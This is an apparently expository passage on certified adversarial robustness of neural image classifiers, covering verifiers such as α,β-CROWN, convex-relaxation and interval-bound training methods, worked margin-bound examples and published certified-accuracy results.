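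Verifiers have also improved, partly by running on graphics processors. A leading example is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer instead of solving a linear program for each bound. Graphics processors can compute this form of convex relaxation quickly. The α part of the method tightens the bounds by adjusting their free parameters with gradient ascent. The β part includes the constraints from each split in the same calculation, so that branch and bound can run without a separate solver. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the relaxation, and it still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

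Developers compare such tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that α,β-CROWN won in July 2026, ahead of Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The benchmarks included image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, as well as tasks unrelated to image classification.

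Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it reaches no answer. The organizers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they accept a proof unless another tool produces a counterexample that they can confirm by running the network on it. A false proof could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample.

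On each benchmark, the tool with the most points receives a score of 100, even if it left many problems unsolved, so the ranking doesn't measure how many robust images a verifier can certify. Proposers also choose the networks and properties, and the time limits for a benchmark may total at most six hours, or 3.6 minutes per image for 100 images. Checking the full CIFAR-10 test set at that limit could take up to 25 days.

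According to De Palma, verifiers still fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite sustained progress in algorithms and hardware. This agrees with Melis and colleagues' estimate that the CRA of one such network was about zero. The networks that verifiers can handle were trained with provable bounds, which lowers their clean accuracy. De Palma therefore uses adversarially trained networks as teachers, to pass some of their accuracy on to certifiable ones.

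## Training on convex relaxations, from 2017

Training a network on a provable bound requires computing the bound for every training image many times, and exact verifiers are far too slow for that. A convex relaxation gives a weaker bound much faster. It replaces the set of values that the network can take over the ball with a larger convex set, and the verifier finds the smallest margin in that larger set. If this margin is positive, it certifies the image. But the larger set also contains values that no image in the ball produces. If one of them has a negative margin, the verifier cannot certify the image, even if the network is robust around it.

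In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) trained ReLU networks with several layers on a bound of this kind.

### From unit bounds to a linear program

The method needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input z of every ReLU. In the first layer, z = w·x + b is a linear function of the image, so over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε the bounds are exact:

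l = w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁ and u = w·x + b + ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The bounds are only approximate in later layers because they depend on the relaxation of earlier layers.

A stable unit needs no relaxation. For an unstable unit, the possible pairs of input z and output y lie on the bent line y = max(0, z), which is not a convex set. The smallest convex set that contains this line between l and u is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

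y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third side of the triangle is the straight line that joins the two ends of the bent ReLU graph. The mixed-integer program of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake reduces to the same triangle if its binary variables can take any value between 0 and 1.

The triangle includes outputs that the real unit cannot produce. With l = −2 and u = 2, for example, a ReLU outputs 0 when z = 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 1.

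Once triangles replace the unstable units, every constraint is linear, and so is the correct class's lead over each rival class. The verifier therefore minimizes each lead by solving a linear program.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose that a network with two inputs has the margin

m(x) = c − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let the image be (0, 0) and the ℓ∞ radius 1, so x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1. When both units are active, their outputs sum to 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is active, its output is also at most 2. The true minimum of the margin is therefore c − 2.

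The input of each unit ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper side of each triangle is y ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two inequalities gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

and the lower bound on the margin is c − 3. The linear program attains this value at the point (1, 0), where each real unit outputs 1 but the triangle allows 1.5.

With c = 2.5, the smallest true margin is 0.5, so the classifier is robust at this image, but the verifier cannot certify this because its lower bound on the margin is −0.5. With c = 3.5, the smallest true margin is 1.5 and the bound is 0.5, so the verifier can certify robustness. The bound is too low by 1 in both cases, but it stays positive in the second because the true margin is larger.

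### The dual as a backward pass

A linear program for a network has at least as many variables as the network has units. Solving one for every image and rival class would be impractical during training, so Wong and Kolter use duality. Every linear minimization problem has a dual, a maximization problem whose feasible solutions give lower bounds on the original minimum. Any feasible solution therefore yields a valid certificate, even if it isn't optimal.

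Wong and Kolter show that a feasible solution comes from a single backward pass through the network, almost identical to the one that computes gradients in ordinary training. With the signs arranged so that each multiplier measures an effect on the margin, it works as follows:

1. Start at the margin with a multiplier of 1.
2. At each linear layer, multiply by the transposed weights.
3. At each ReLU, multiply by 0 if the unit is always off, by 1 if it is always on, and by u/(u − l) if it is unstable.
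4. Continue back to the image, which gives one coefficient for each pixel value. Call the list of coefficients a.

The lower bound on the margin is then

J = a·x + β − ε‖a‖₁ − Σⱼ |lⱼ| · max(0, −gⱼ)

where β collects the constants of all the layers, each weighted by its multiplier. The sum runs over the unstable units, and gⱼ is the multiplier of unit j after step 3. The first three terms are the same calculation as for a linear classifier. The last term accounts for the unstable units that can lower the margin. For those, the worst case lies on the upper side of the triangle, which is above the real output.

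When an unstable unit raises the margin, the worst case lies on the lower sides of the triangle, where the dual allows any slope from 0 to 1. Wong and Kolter fix the slope at u/(u − l), which makes the whole backward pass linear. α,β-CROWN later tuned these slopes by gradient ascent instead.

In the two-input example, both units start with a multiplier of −1, and the slope 2/(2 + 2) halves it to −1/2. The coefficient of x₁ is −1/2 − 1/2 = −1, and that of x₂ is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0. The bound is

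J = 0 + c − 1 − (2 · 1/2 + 2 · 1/2) = c − 3

which in this case equals the exact solution of the linear program.

The same calculation gives the bounds l and u in the deeper layers. Layer by layer, the algorithm treats each unit's input as if it were the network's output and bounds it from below and above.

For training, Wong and Kolter compute J for each rival class. They then apply the ordinary loss function, with −J as each rival's score and 0 as the true class's score. Since the loss grows with a rival's lead, this gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Every step is differentiable, including the calculation of l and u, so gradient descent can increase the margins and tighten the bounds. Some runs on MNIST failed to converge at the full radius of 0.1, but succeeded when Wong and Kolter started at 0.05 and increased the radius gradually over the first half of training.

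### Certified accuracy in 2017 and 2018

Wong and Kolter tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and a set of sensor measurements of human activity. Fashion-MNIST and SVHN are about as difficult as MNIST or harder. The figures are percentages.

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
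| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 98.93 | 18.32 | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | On the bound | 98.20 | 95.89 | 94.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 90.64 | 18.15 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | On the bound | 78.27 | 68.37 | 65.47 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Ordinary | 83.99 | 16.57 | 0 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | On the bound | 79.62 | 66.26 | 59.33 |
| Human activity, 0.05 | Ordinary | 95.05 | 36.18 | 18.44 |
| Human activity, 0.05 | On the bound | 92.20 | 78.48 | 78.10 |

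The paper's text gives a slightly lower CRA for SVHN, 57.91%. On MNIST, the typical certified radius of a correctly classified digit rose from about 0.007 after ordinary training to 0.1. The CRA of 94.18% almost equals the 94.33% Xiao and colleagues later achieved with an exact verifier at the same radius. On Fashion-MNIST, training on the bound lowered clean accuracy by 12 points, while CRA was only 3 points below accuracy under PGD.

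At about the same time, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained networks with one hidden layer on a different relaxation. The margin can fall by at most ε times the size of its largest gradient in the ball, where size is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. To bound that gradient, they let the slope of each hidden unit take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the input. The resulting quadratic problem is similar to an NP-hard problem about graphs, and they relaxed it to a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices. The program's dual requires only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. This eigenvalue depends on the weights but not on the image, so one calculation is enough for the whole test set. On MNIST at radius 0.1, their network had a clean accuracy of 95.8% and a CRA of 65%. Wong and Kolter's much higher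 CRA came from a convolutional network. On networks with one hidden layer, their method gave a higher CRA than the semidefinite method but a lower clean accuracy.

In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) extended the linear-programming method to larger networks and to CIFAR-10. They also derived the dual for residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Their results for single networks follow.

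| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 98.63 | 95.01 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 98.92 | 96.33 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 85.13 | 56.90 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 87.39 | 54.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 61.09 | 47.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 68.72 | 53.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Residual | 68.28 | 53.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 27.76 | 20.75 |
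| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 19.44 | 16.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual | 28.67 | 21.78 |

The previous best CRA on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 20%, so 53.89% was a large improvement. The paper's headline figure at this radius is 63.6%, but it comes from a cascade of several networks, and Mangal and colleagues later showed that the certificates from such cascades are unsound.

The same paper has results for ℓ2 perturbations, including a CRA of 51.96% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, a value that later became one of the commonly used radii. Wong and colleagues chose it so that the ℓ2 ball would have roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. Their conversion formula gives 36/255 for 1,024 values, the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, but about 63/255 for all 3,072 colour values.

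At radius 8/255, the residual network had a CRA of 21.78% and classified only 28.67% of unperturbed images correctly. Even a perfect verifier could therefore have raised its CRA by at most 6.9 points, because the network misclassified the other 71.3% of images without any perturbation.

### Slack that builds up with depth

Loose bounds in one layer make the bounds in the next layer looser. In the two-input example with c = 2.5, suppose the network feeds m(x) into another ReLU. The true input to this unit is never below 0.5, so the unit is always on and needs no relaxation. But its computed lower bound is −0.5, so the verifier classifies it as unstable and encloses it in a triangle, which loosens the bounds further.

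Wong and Kolter measured how far such errors can grow in a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units. At radius 0.05, one of its outputs ranged from 1.81 to 1.85. The triangle relaxation matched this closely, but a cruder method, which treats each unit's range as independent of the others, gave −11.68 to 13.47. The two methods give identical bounds in the first hidden layer, so the whole difference comes from the later layers. At radius 0.25, the triangle relaxation also became much looser, because more units were unstable.

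Such slack helps explain why the networks with ordinary training had a CRA of 0 on all three image sets, although 17% to 18% of the test images withstood PGD. It explains much less about networks trained on the bound, for which the gap between accuracy under PGD and CRA was only 1.7 points on MNIST. Wong and colleagues also trained networks with two, four and six convolutional layers on MNIST at radius 0.1. CRA rose with depth, from 94.72% to 95.63% and 95.80%. Training on the bound evidently found weights for which the extra layers did little harm, at least at this small radius.

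### The cost of computing the bound

The term ε‖a‖₁ takes a lot of computation when the algorithm needs it for every unit in the network. Summing the absolute coefficients requires knowing each one, so Wong and Kolter send one vector through the network for every pixel value and another for every unstable unit. In the worst case, the computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units.

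Their MNIST classifier, with two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 100 units, took about five hours to train on one graphics processor. They estimated that the method needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and considered it completely infeasible for ImageNet-sized images.

Wong and colleagues reduced the computation in 2018 by estimating the sum ‖a‖₁ instead of calculating it exactly. Let r be a list of random numbers drawn independently from the standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. The product a·r then behaves like a single Cauchy number multiplied by ‖a‖₁. The median absolute value of a standard Cauchy number is 1, so the median of |a·r| over many random lists estimates ‖a‖₁. The algorithm only has to pass the random lists through the network to get these products, and a similar estimate covers the unstable units.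 Most of the experiments used 50 lists, whatever the size of the image.

With the estimate, computation grows in proportion to the number of hidden units. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at roughly 50,000 units, while the estimate handled 4.2 million in under a second. Training with the estimate instead of the exact method lowered CRA only slightly, from 95.52% to 95.01% for the small network on MNIST at radius 0.1. The estimate is not a proof, but computing the exact bound is feasible again at test time because gradients do not have to be stored.

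Once training required less computation, larger networks could be used to test whether network size had been limiting CRA. The residual network for CIFAR-10 had 107,496 hidden units, 17 times as many as the small one, and each pass through the training data took 28 minutes instead of 48 seconds. CRA rose by 6.6 points at radius 2/255 but by only 1.0 point at 8/255. The large network, with ten times as many units as the small one, had a lower CRA than the small one at 8/255, as did the large MNIST network at radius 0.3. The computation required for training had therefore limited CRA at small radii, but something else kept it low at large radii.

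### Training pressure that removes capacity

Minimizing the bound also changes what the network can represent. Two terms in J reduce the certified margin, and training can shrink both by simplifying the network. The term ε‖a‖₁ falls when weights move towards zero, and the sum over unstable units falls when those units become stable or later layers stop using their outputs.

In Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, the convolutional filters, small patterns of weights applied across the image, were highly sparse, and some were all zeros. Few units were unstable in any layer. On average, more than half the units in the first layer and about 90% in the third were always off throughout the ball around a training image. These counts alone do not show a loss of capacity, because a unit that is off around one image may be active around another, but a filter of zeros contributes nothing for any image.

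Stable units make the bound tighter and faster to compute, and also make the network closer to linear around each image. In 2018, Wong and colleagues wrote that even their large networks were typically so over-regularized that many filters and weights became exactly zero. This fits the results at large radii, where the penalty is strongest and additional units brought little or no improvement. They also noticed a conflict with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales values inside a network during training. It can help training converge, but it shifts the units' inputs towards zero, where more units are unstable and the bound is looser.

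An experiment on the human-activity data separates the effect of this pressure from the effect of looseness in the bound. Wong and Kolter trained a network with one hidden layer at several perturbation radii and compared its certified robust accuracy with its accuracy under the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

| ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
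| 0.05 | 90.80 | 77.80 | 77.20 |
| 0.1 | 84.26 | 63.38 | 62.91 |
| 0.25 | 52.34 | 35.76 | 35.53 |
| 0.5 | 52.92 | 32.68 | 32.14 |
| 1 | 18.20 | 18.20 | 18.20 |

True robust accuracy lies between the last two columns, which never differ by more than 0.6 points, so the bound was nearly exact at every radius. Even so, CRA fell from 77% to 18%, and clean accuracy also fell. At radius 1 the attack had no effect, as one would expect if the network gave nearly every input the same label.

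Some of this decline may be unavoidable, because no classifier can be robust on both of two inputs from different classes if their balls overlap. But on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues classified almost half the images correctly under PGD attack and kept most of its clean accuracy. The residual network's clean accuracy of 28.67% is therefore hard to explain by the radius alone.

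### The convex relaxation barrier

Wong and Kolter fix the slopes instead of solving the linear programs exactly, so their bound is not the tightest that the triangle relaxation allows. A tighter bound might certify many more images. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* by computing the best bound that any method of this type could achieve.

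Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of verifiers, which relax each nonlinear unit separately, share a limit they call the convex relaxation barrier. None of these verifiers can give a better bound than a linear program that uses the tightest convex relaxation of every unit, which for a ReLU is the triangle. The family includes Wong and Kolter's method, as well as CROWN and DeepPoly, which pass linear bounds through the network layer by layer. Solving the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem doesn't avoid the limit, because that dual has the same optimum as the linear program.

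To reach the limit, they had to solve two linear programs for nearly every unit in a network, one for l and one for u, and then one for each rival class. Their experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows MNIST results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The last three columns show the CRA that three verifiers could prove for the same network: an exact verifier limited to one hour per image, the best possible triangle bound, and Wong and Kolter's fast dual bound.

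| Training and ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact verifier | Best triangle bound | Fast dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 97.95 | 79.63 | 51.33 | 34.30 | 24.15 |
| PGD, 0.03 | 98.47 | 95.83 | 94.22 | 89.96 | 86.60 |
| PGD, 0.1 | 96.67 | 84.14 | 65.63 | 38.41 | 28.66 |
| On the dual bound, 0.1 | 95.91 | 86.61 | 85.55 | 82.76 | 81.68 |
| On the dual bound, 0.3 | 60.78 | 42.71 | 40.15 | 39.83 | 33.15 |

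For the network trained against PGD at radius 0.1, the best triangle bound raised CRA by about 10 points but left it at least 27 points below true robust accuracy, which is not known exactly because the exact verifier ran out of time on some images. The exact verifier decided every image for the network trained on the dual bound at the same radius. For that network, the best triangle bound raised CRA by only about 1 point, to within 3 points of true robust accuracy.

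The gap can be large even in a shallow network. Salman and colleagues also trained a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units against PGD at radius 0.1. The best triangle bound proved a CRA of 39.86%, compared with at least 69.19% for the exact verifier. With only one hidden layer, the bounds l and u are exact, so the entire gap of at least 29 points comes from the triangles.

Salman and colleagues also measured the largest radius each method could certify, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the dual bound. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. The true gap is smaller than these ratios suggest if PGD missed closer adversarial examples, and ten images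 are a small sample.

The results suggest that a better solver for the triangle relaxation cannot do much to raise the certified robust accuracy (CRA) of a network trained without the relaxation. Such a network may be robust on most images and still have a low CRA under every verifier in the family. The alternatives are to use a verifier from outside the family or to train a different network for which the relaxation is accurate.

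### Tighter relaxations and branching

One way past the barrier is to relax a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. In the two-input example, x₁ is at most 1, so

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂

The right-hand sides add up to 2, which gives the true minimum, c − 2. The triangle doesn't reach this minimum because it relates each output only to the sum z, not to x₁ and x₂ separately. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also tightens the relaxation one unit at a time. On a public collection of verification problems, its fast algorithm outperformed the strongest possible method limited by the barrier.

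Other relaxations constrain several units jointly. In the example, the two outputs always satisfy y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, and adding this inequality to the linear program also raises the bound to c − 2. Semidefinite relaxations can also account for how the units in a layer vary together. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, extended their earlier approach to ReLU networks of any depth and obtained meaningful guarantees for three networks not trained for this relaxation. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can still give tighter bounds than a semidefinite one, for example when a layer has only one unit.

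Branch and bound removes the slack by splitting unstable units into their two cases. In the example it needs two splits:

- Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first unit is off, and the bound is already c − 2.
- Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first unit needs no triangle, but the triangle on the second still gives only c − 3. A further split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ raises the bound to c − 2 in both parts.

With c = 2.5, this certifies the image that the triangle relaxation could not. A network with hundreds of unstable units may need far more splits.

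Tighter verification methods can increase the certified robust accuracy of a trained network, but they need more computation and still leave some images undecided. *Cascading Robustness Verification* tested an MNIST network trained on a semidefinite bound. A semidefinite verifier certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes and failed to converge on some of the others. Running a linear-programming verifier first, then the semidefinite one only on the images it could not certify, certified 36% in 72 minutes. True robust accuracy was at most 48%, so up to 12 percentage points of it remained uncertified.

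Training can also avoid the barrier by finding a network for which the chosen relaxation is accurate, even if that relaxation is loose in general. Interval bounds, which limit each unit's output separately, give only c − 4 in the two-input example. Salman and colleagues point out that Gowal and colleagues nevertheless trained networks on interval bounds in 2018 and achieved the best certified accuracy of the time.

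## Interval bounds and mixed losses, from 2018

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer, and treats the units in a layer as if they varied independently. It takes less computation than the triangle relaxation but gives looser bounds. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) made IBP a practical way to train large networks. Most of the best ReLU networks since then have used interval bounds in training, although the later ones use them only as part of the loss.

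### A box at every layer

IBP encloses the possible values of each layer in a box, which has a midpoint μ and a half-width r for every unit. For an ℓ∞ ball, the first box has the image x as its midpoint and a half-width of ε for every pixel value. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns the box into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The bounds on each unit's input are then l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). These two values give the midpoint and half-width for the next layer.

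The two-input network from the previous section, with margin m(x) = c − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how this loses precision. At the image (0, 0) and radius 1, the steps are:

1. Both inputs have midpoint 0 and half-width 1.
2. Both hidden units have midpoint 0 and half-width 1 + 1 = 2, so their inputs range from −2 to 2.
3. After the ReLU, both outputs range from 0 to 2, with midpoint 1 and half-width 1.
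4. The margin has midpoint c − 2 and half-width 2, so it ranges from c − 4 to c.

The true minimum is c − 2. The triangle relaxation gives c − 3 and the interval bound gives c − 4, so the interval bound is twice as far off. It allows both units to output 2 at once, although the first outputs 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), because a box doesn't capture their shared dependence on x₂.

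Gowal and colleagues avoid one source of looseness in the bounds by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction of the scores. Suppose the true class has score h and a rival has score h − 1, where h ranges from 0 to 5. Bounding the scores separately gives at least 0 for the true class and at most 4 for the rival, so the lower bound on the lead is −4. Merging the two steps cancels h and gives the exact lead of 1.

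A linear layer needs only two matrix multiplications, so the bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice. This is far less than Wong and Kolter's method needs, so Gowal and colleagues could try many more training settings and train a larger CIFAR-10 network. Their network had 230,000 hidden units, more than twice as many as Wong and colleagues' residual network.

### Training on the interval bound

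For training, Gowal and colleagues build a set of worst-case scores in which the true class has its lowest possible lead over each rival. They combine the loss on these scores with the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image:

L = κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_IBP

Earlier researchers had trained on interval bounds, but Gowal and colleagues found that training was unstable without further measures. They therefore started with ordinary training (κ = 1 and ε = 0), then slowly lowered κ to 1/2 and raised ε to its target. Setting the final ε above the radius used for testing made their networks generalize better.

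Gowal and colleagues improved on the best earlier CRA for single networks in all three of their main comparisons. On MNIST, CRA rose from 96.33% to 97.77% at radius 0.1 and from 80.68% to 91.95% at radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 21.78% to 32.04% at radius 8/255. They also trained the first provably robust network for ImageNet, using photographs downscaled to 64×64 pixels. Its CRA at radius 1/255 was 6.13%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes.

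The comparison is imperfect because Gowal and colleagues certified their networks with a mixed-integer solver, limited to ten minutes per image, while the earlier CIFAR-10 figure came from the weaker dual bound. But the verifier cannot explain all of the improvement on CIFAR-10, because 32.04% is higher than even the clean accuracy of the earlier network.

### Combining interval and linear bounds

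In 2019 Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of bound in a method called CROWN-IBP. Interval arithmetic bounds all the hidden units, and the linear method CROWN then uses those bounds to bound the final scores (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). One backward pass through the network for the final scores takes much less computation than a separate pass for every hidden unit.

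In the two-input network, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds on the hidden units because there is only one hidden layer, so CROWN-IBP reaches c − 3, the same value as the triangle relaxation. In deeper networks, CROWN-IBP is generally looser than the triangle relaxation because the interval bounds on later hidden units are no longer exact.

Zhang and colleagues train on a weighted average of the two bounds, with weight β on CROWN-IBP and 1 − β on IBP. They lower β as the radius grows, shifting the weight to IBP. In the example, the average is c − 4 + β, which moves from c − 3 towards c − 4 during training. The tighter CROWN-IBP bound helps while the network is still far from certifiable.

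The published CROWN-IBP network had a CRA of 33.38% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly above the 32.04% of Gowal and colleagues. Shi and colleagues raised the figure for plain IBP to 34.97% in 2021. They added batch normalization and a penalty applied early in training, and they made the initial weights small enough to keep the boxes from growing rapidly with depth.

### The paradox of certified training

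Tighter bounds often do not train better networks, even though they are closer to the worst-case loss. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and colleagues, 2021) examines why. According to Melis and colleagues, the paper attributes the problem to the discontinuity that tighter relaxations introduce and the difficulty of minimizing the resulting loss. It also considers sensitivity, which is how much the bound changes when the weights change slightly.

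A single ReLU shows how a discontinuity can arise. Suppose the margin contains +ReLU(z), with z between l = −1 and u. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by a straight line through the origin, normally with slope 1 if u is greater than −l and slope 0 otherwise, because that choice leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper bounding lines. As u rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the slope jumps from 0 to 1 and the lower bound drops from 0 to −1. A tiny change in the weights can cause this drop, and the gradient on either side does not reflect it. The interval lower bound is 0 at both values of u.

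The bounds also depend on the weights differently. In IBP, each layer's weights enter once, through Wμ and |W|r, so the output bound is piecewise linear in those weights when the other layers are fixed. In Wong and Kolter's method, an early layer's weights enter again through the slopes u/(u − l) of later units. The backward pass multiplies these slopes together, which makes the effect of a training step harder to predict.

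Lee and colleagues (2021) linked performance to the smoothness of the loss. De Palma cites both groups as finding that the loosest relaxations train best because their losses are relatively smooth and continuous.

If roughness is the obstacle, removing it while keeping the tight bound should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

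L_σ(θ) = E[ L(θ + σξ) ], with ξ drawn from a standard normal distribution

In the single-ReLU example, adding noise of size σ to u turns the jump at u = 1 into the smooth curve −Φ((u − 1)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The curve slopes on both sides of u = 1, so gradient descent can respond to it. Training with tight relaxations produced better networks when smoothing of this kind was used, which supports the view that their disadvantage comes from the optimization and not from the bounds themselves.

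The paradox also depends on the radius. Kaulen and colleagues tuned CROWN-IBP and IBP with the same procedure on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached a CRA of 60.94% and IBP 55.99%, and the CROWN-IBP network was also 7 points more accurate on clean images. At 8/255, IBP was ahead, with 35.35% against 34.41%. Consistent with this pattern, the best final values of β were higher at 2/255 and near zero at 8/255, where CROWN-IBP training effectively ended on plain interval bounds.

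### What interval training does to the weights

Gowal and colleagues explain their results by the way training changes the weights until the interval bound is tight. A variant of the two-input network shows how. Let

m(x) = c − ReLU(x₁ + t·x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − t·x₂)

where t is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the network uses x₂. At the same image and radius:

- the true minimum is c − 2 for every t
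- the triangle bound is c − 2 − t
- the interval bound is c − 2 − 2t.

Lowering t does not improve true robustness at this image, but it raises the triangle bound, and it raises the interval bound twice as fast. Training on either bound therefore pushes t towards 0, where both bounds are exact. At t = 0, the margin is c − 2·ReLU(x₁), which no longer depends on x₂. If x₂ helps to tell the classes apart on other images, the network gains a better certificate but loses accuracy.

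The same pressure acts on larger networks because |W| discards the signs of the weights. Suppose a pixel affects an output through 100 linear units, and the product of the weights along each path is +1 or −1 at random. Most of the paths cancel, so a change in the pixel typically changes the output by about 8 times as much. The interval rule adds the absolute values and gives a factor of 100. The two factors agree only if all the paths from a given pixel to a given output have the same sign. Training can bring them closer by giving the paths the same sign or by removing some of them, but either change restricts how the network can combine image features.

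Experiments are consistent with this account. Melis and colleagues report that *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely interval bounds follow a network's true output range, and found that only training methods that used IBP made the bounds tighter. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues found that certified networks have sparser activations, meaning fewer of their units are on for a given image.

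IBP training greatly reduces clean accuracy. The seven-layer network that reaches 91.27% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training reaches 67.49% after IBP training for radius 2/255, and 48.51% for radius 8/255. But IBP training also makes a network's robustness easy to prove. Kaulen and colleagues retrained an IBP network for radius 2/255 with earlier published settings. It withstood an attack on 57.50% of the images, and CROWN certified 53.21% without branching, which left only 4.3 percentage points undecided.

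### Small boxes

By 2022, verifiers based on branch and bound could certify many images that a single pass of interval or linear bounds could not. Researchers no longer had to train networks that interval bounds alone could certify, so they could accept somewhat looser bounds in exchange for higher clean accuracy.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies IBP to a small part of the ball:

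1. Run PGD to find a perturbed image with a high loss.
2. Choose a smaller radius τ = λε, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Move the perturbed image just far enough inwards that a box of radius τ around it fits inside the original ball.
4. Pass this small box through the network with IBP and train on the resulting bound.

The method is adversarial training when λ = 0, since the box is a single point, and IBP training when λ = 1, since the box is the whole ball. In the two-input network with t = 1, suppose PGD finds the worst point (1, 0). For λ = 0.1, the small box is centred at (0.9, 0), and x₁ ranges from 0.8 to 1 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1. Both hidden units output at most 1.1, so the bound is c − 2.2, which is much closer to the true minimum of c − 2 than the bound of c − 4 for the whole ball.

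SABR uses this value only for training. It is not a certificate in general, because the small box covers only part of the ball and the attack may have missed a worse point elsewhere. A verifier checks the whole ball after training, so the finished network's CRA is still sound.

TAPS, which Mao, Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses IBP for the first part of the network and adversarial training for the second. The attack in the second part tends to underestimate the worst-case loss, which partly offsets IBP's overestimate. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box instead of the full perturbation ball.

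### Losses with an adjustable weight

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) made the mixture explicit. Their simplest loss, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss:

L(α) = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP

L_adv is the loss at the point that PGD finds, and L_IBP is the loss computed from the interval bounds. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, which minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and setting α = 1 gives IBP training, which minimizes an upper bound.

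CC-IBP takes the average earlier. For each rival class j, it combines the true class's lead at the adversarial point with the IBP lower bound on that lead,

d_j(α) = (1 − α) · d_j(x_adv) + α · d_j(IBP)

and then computes the loss on the combined leads. The endpoints are the same as for MTL-IBP, but the values between them differ. Take the two-input network with c = 3 and two classes. The lead is 1 at the adversarial point and the interval bound is −1. With α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages these to 0, where the loss log(1 + e^(−d)) is 0.69. MTL-IBP averages the losses at 1 and −1, which are 0.31 and 1.31, and gets 0.81. For a convex loss such as this one, the MTL-IBP value is never lower.

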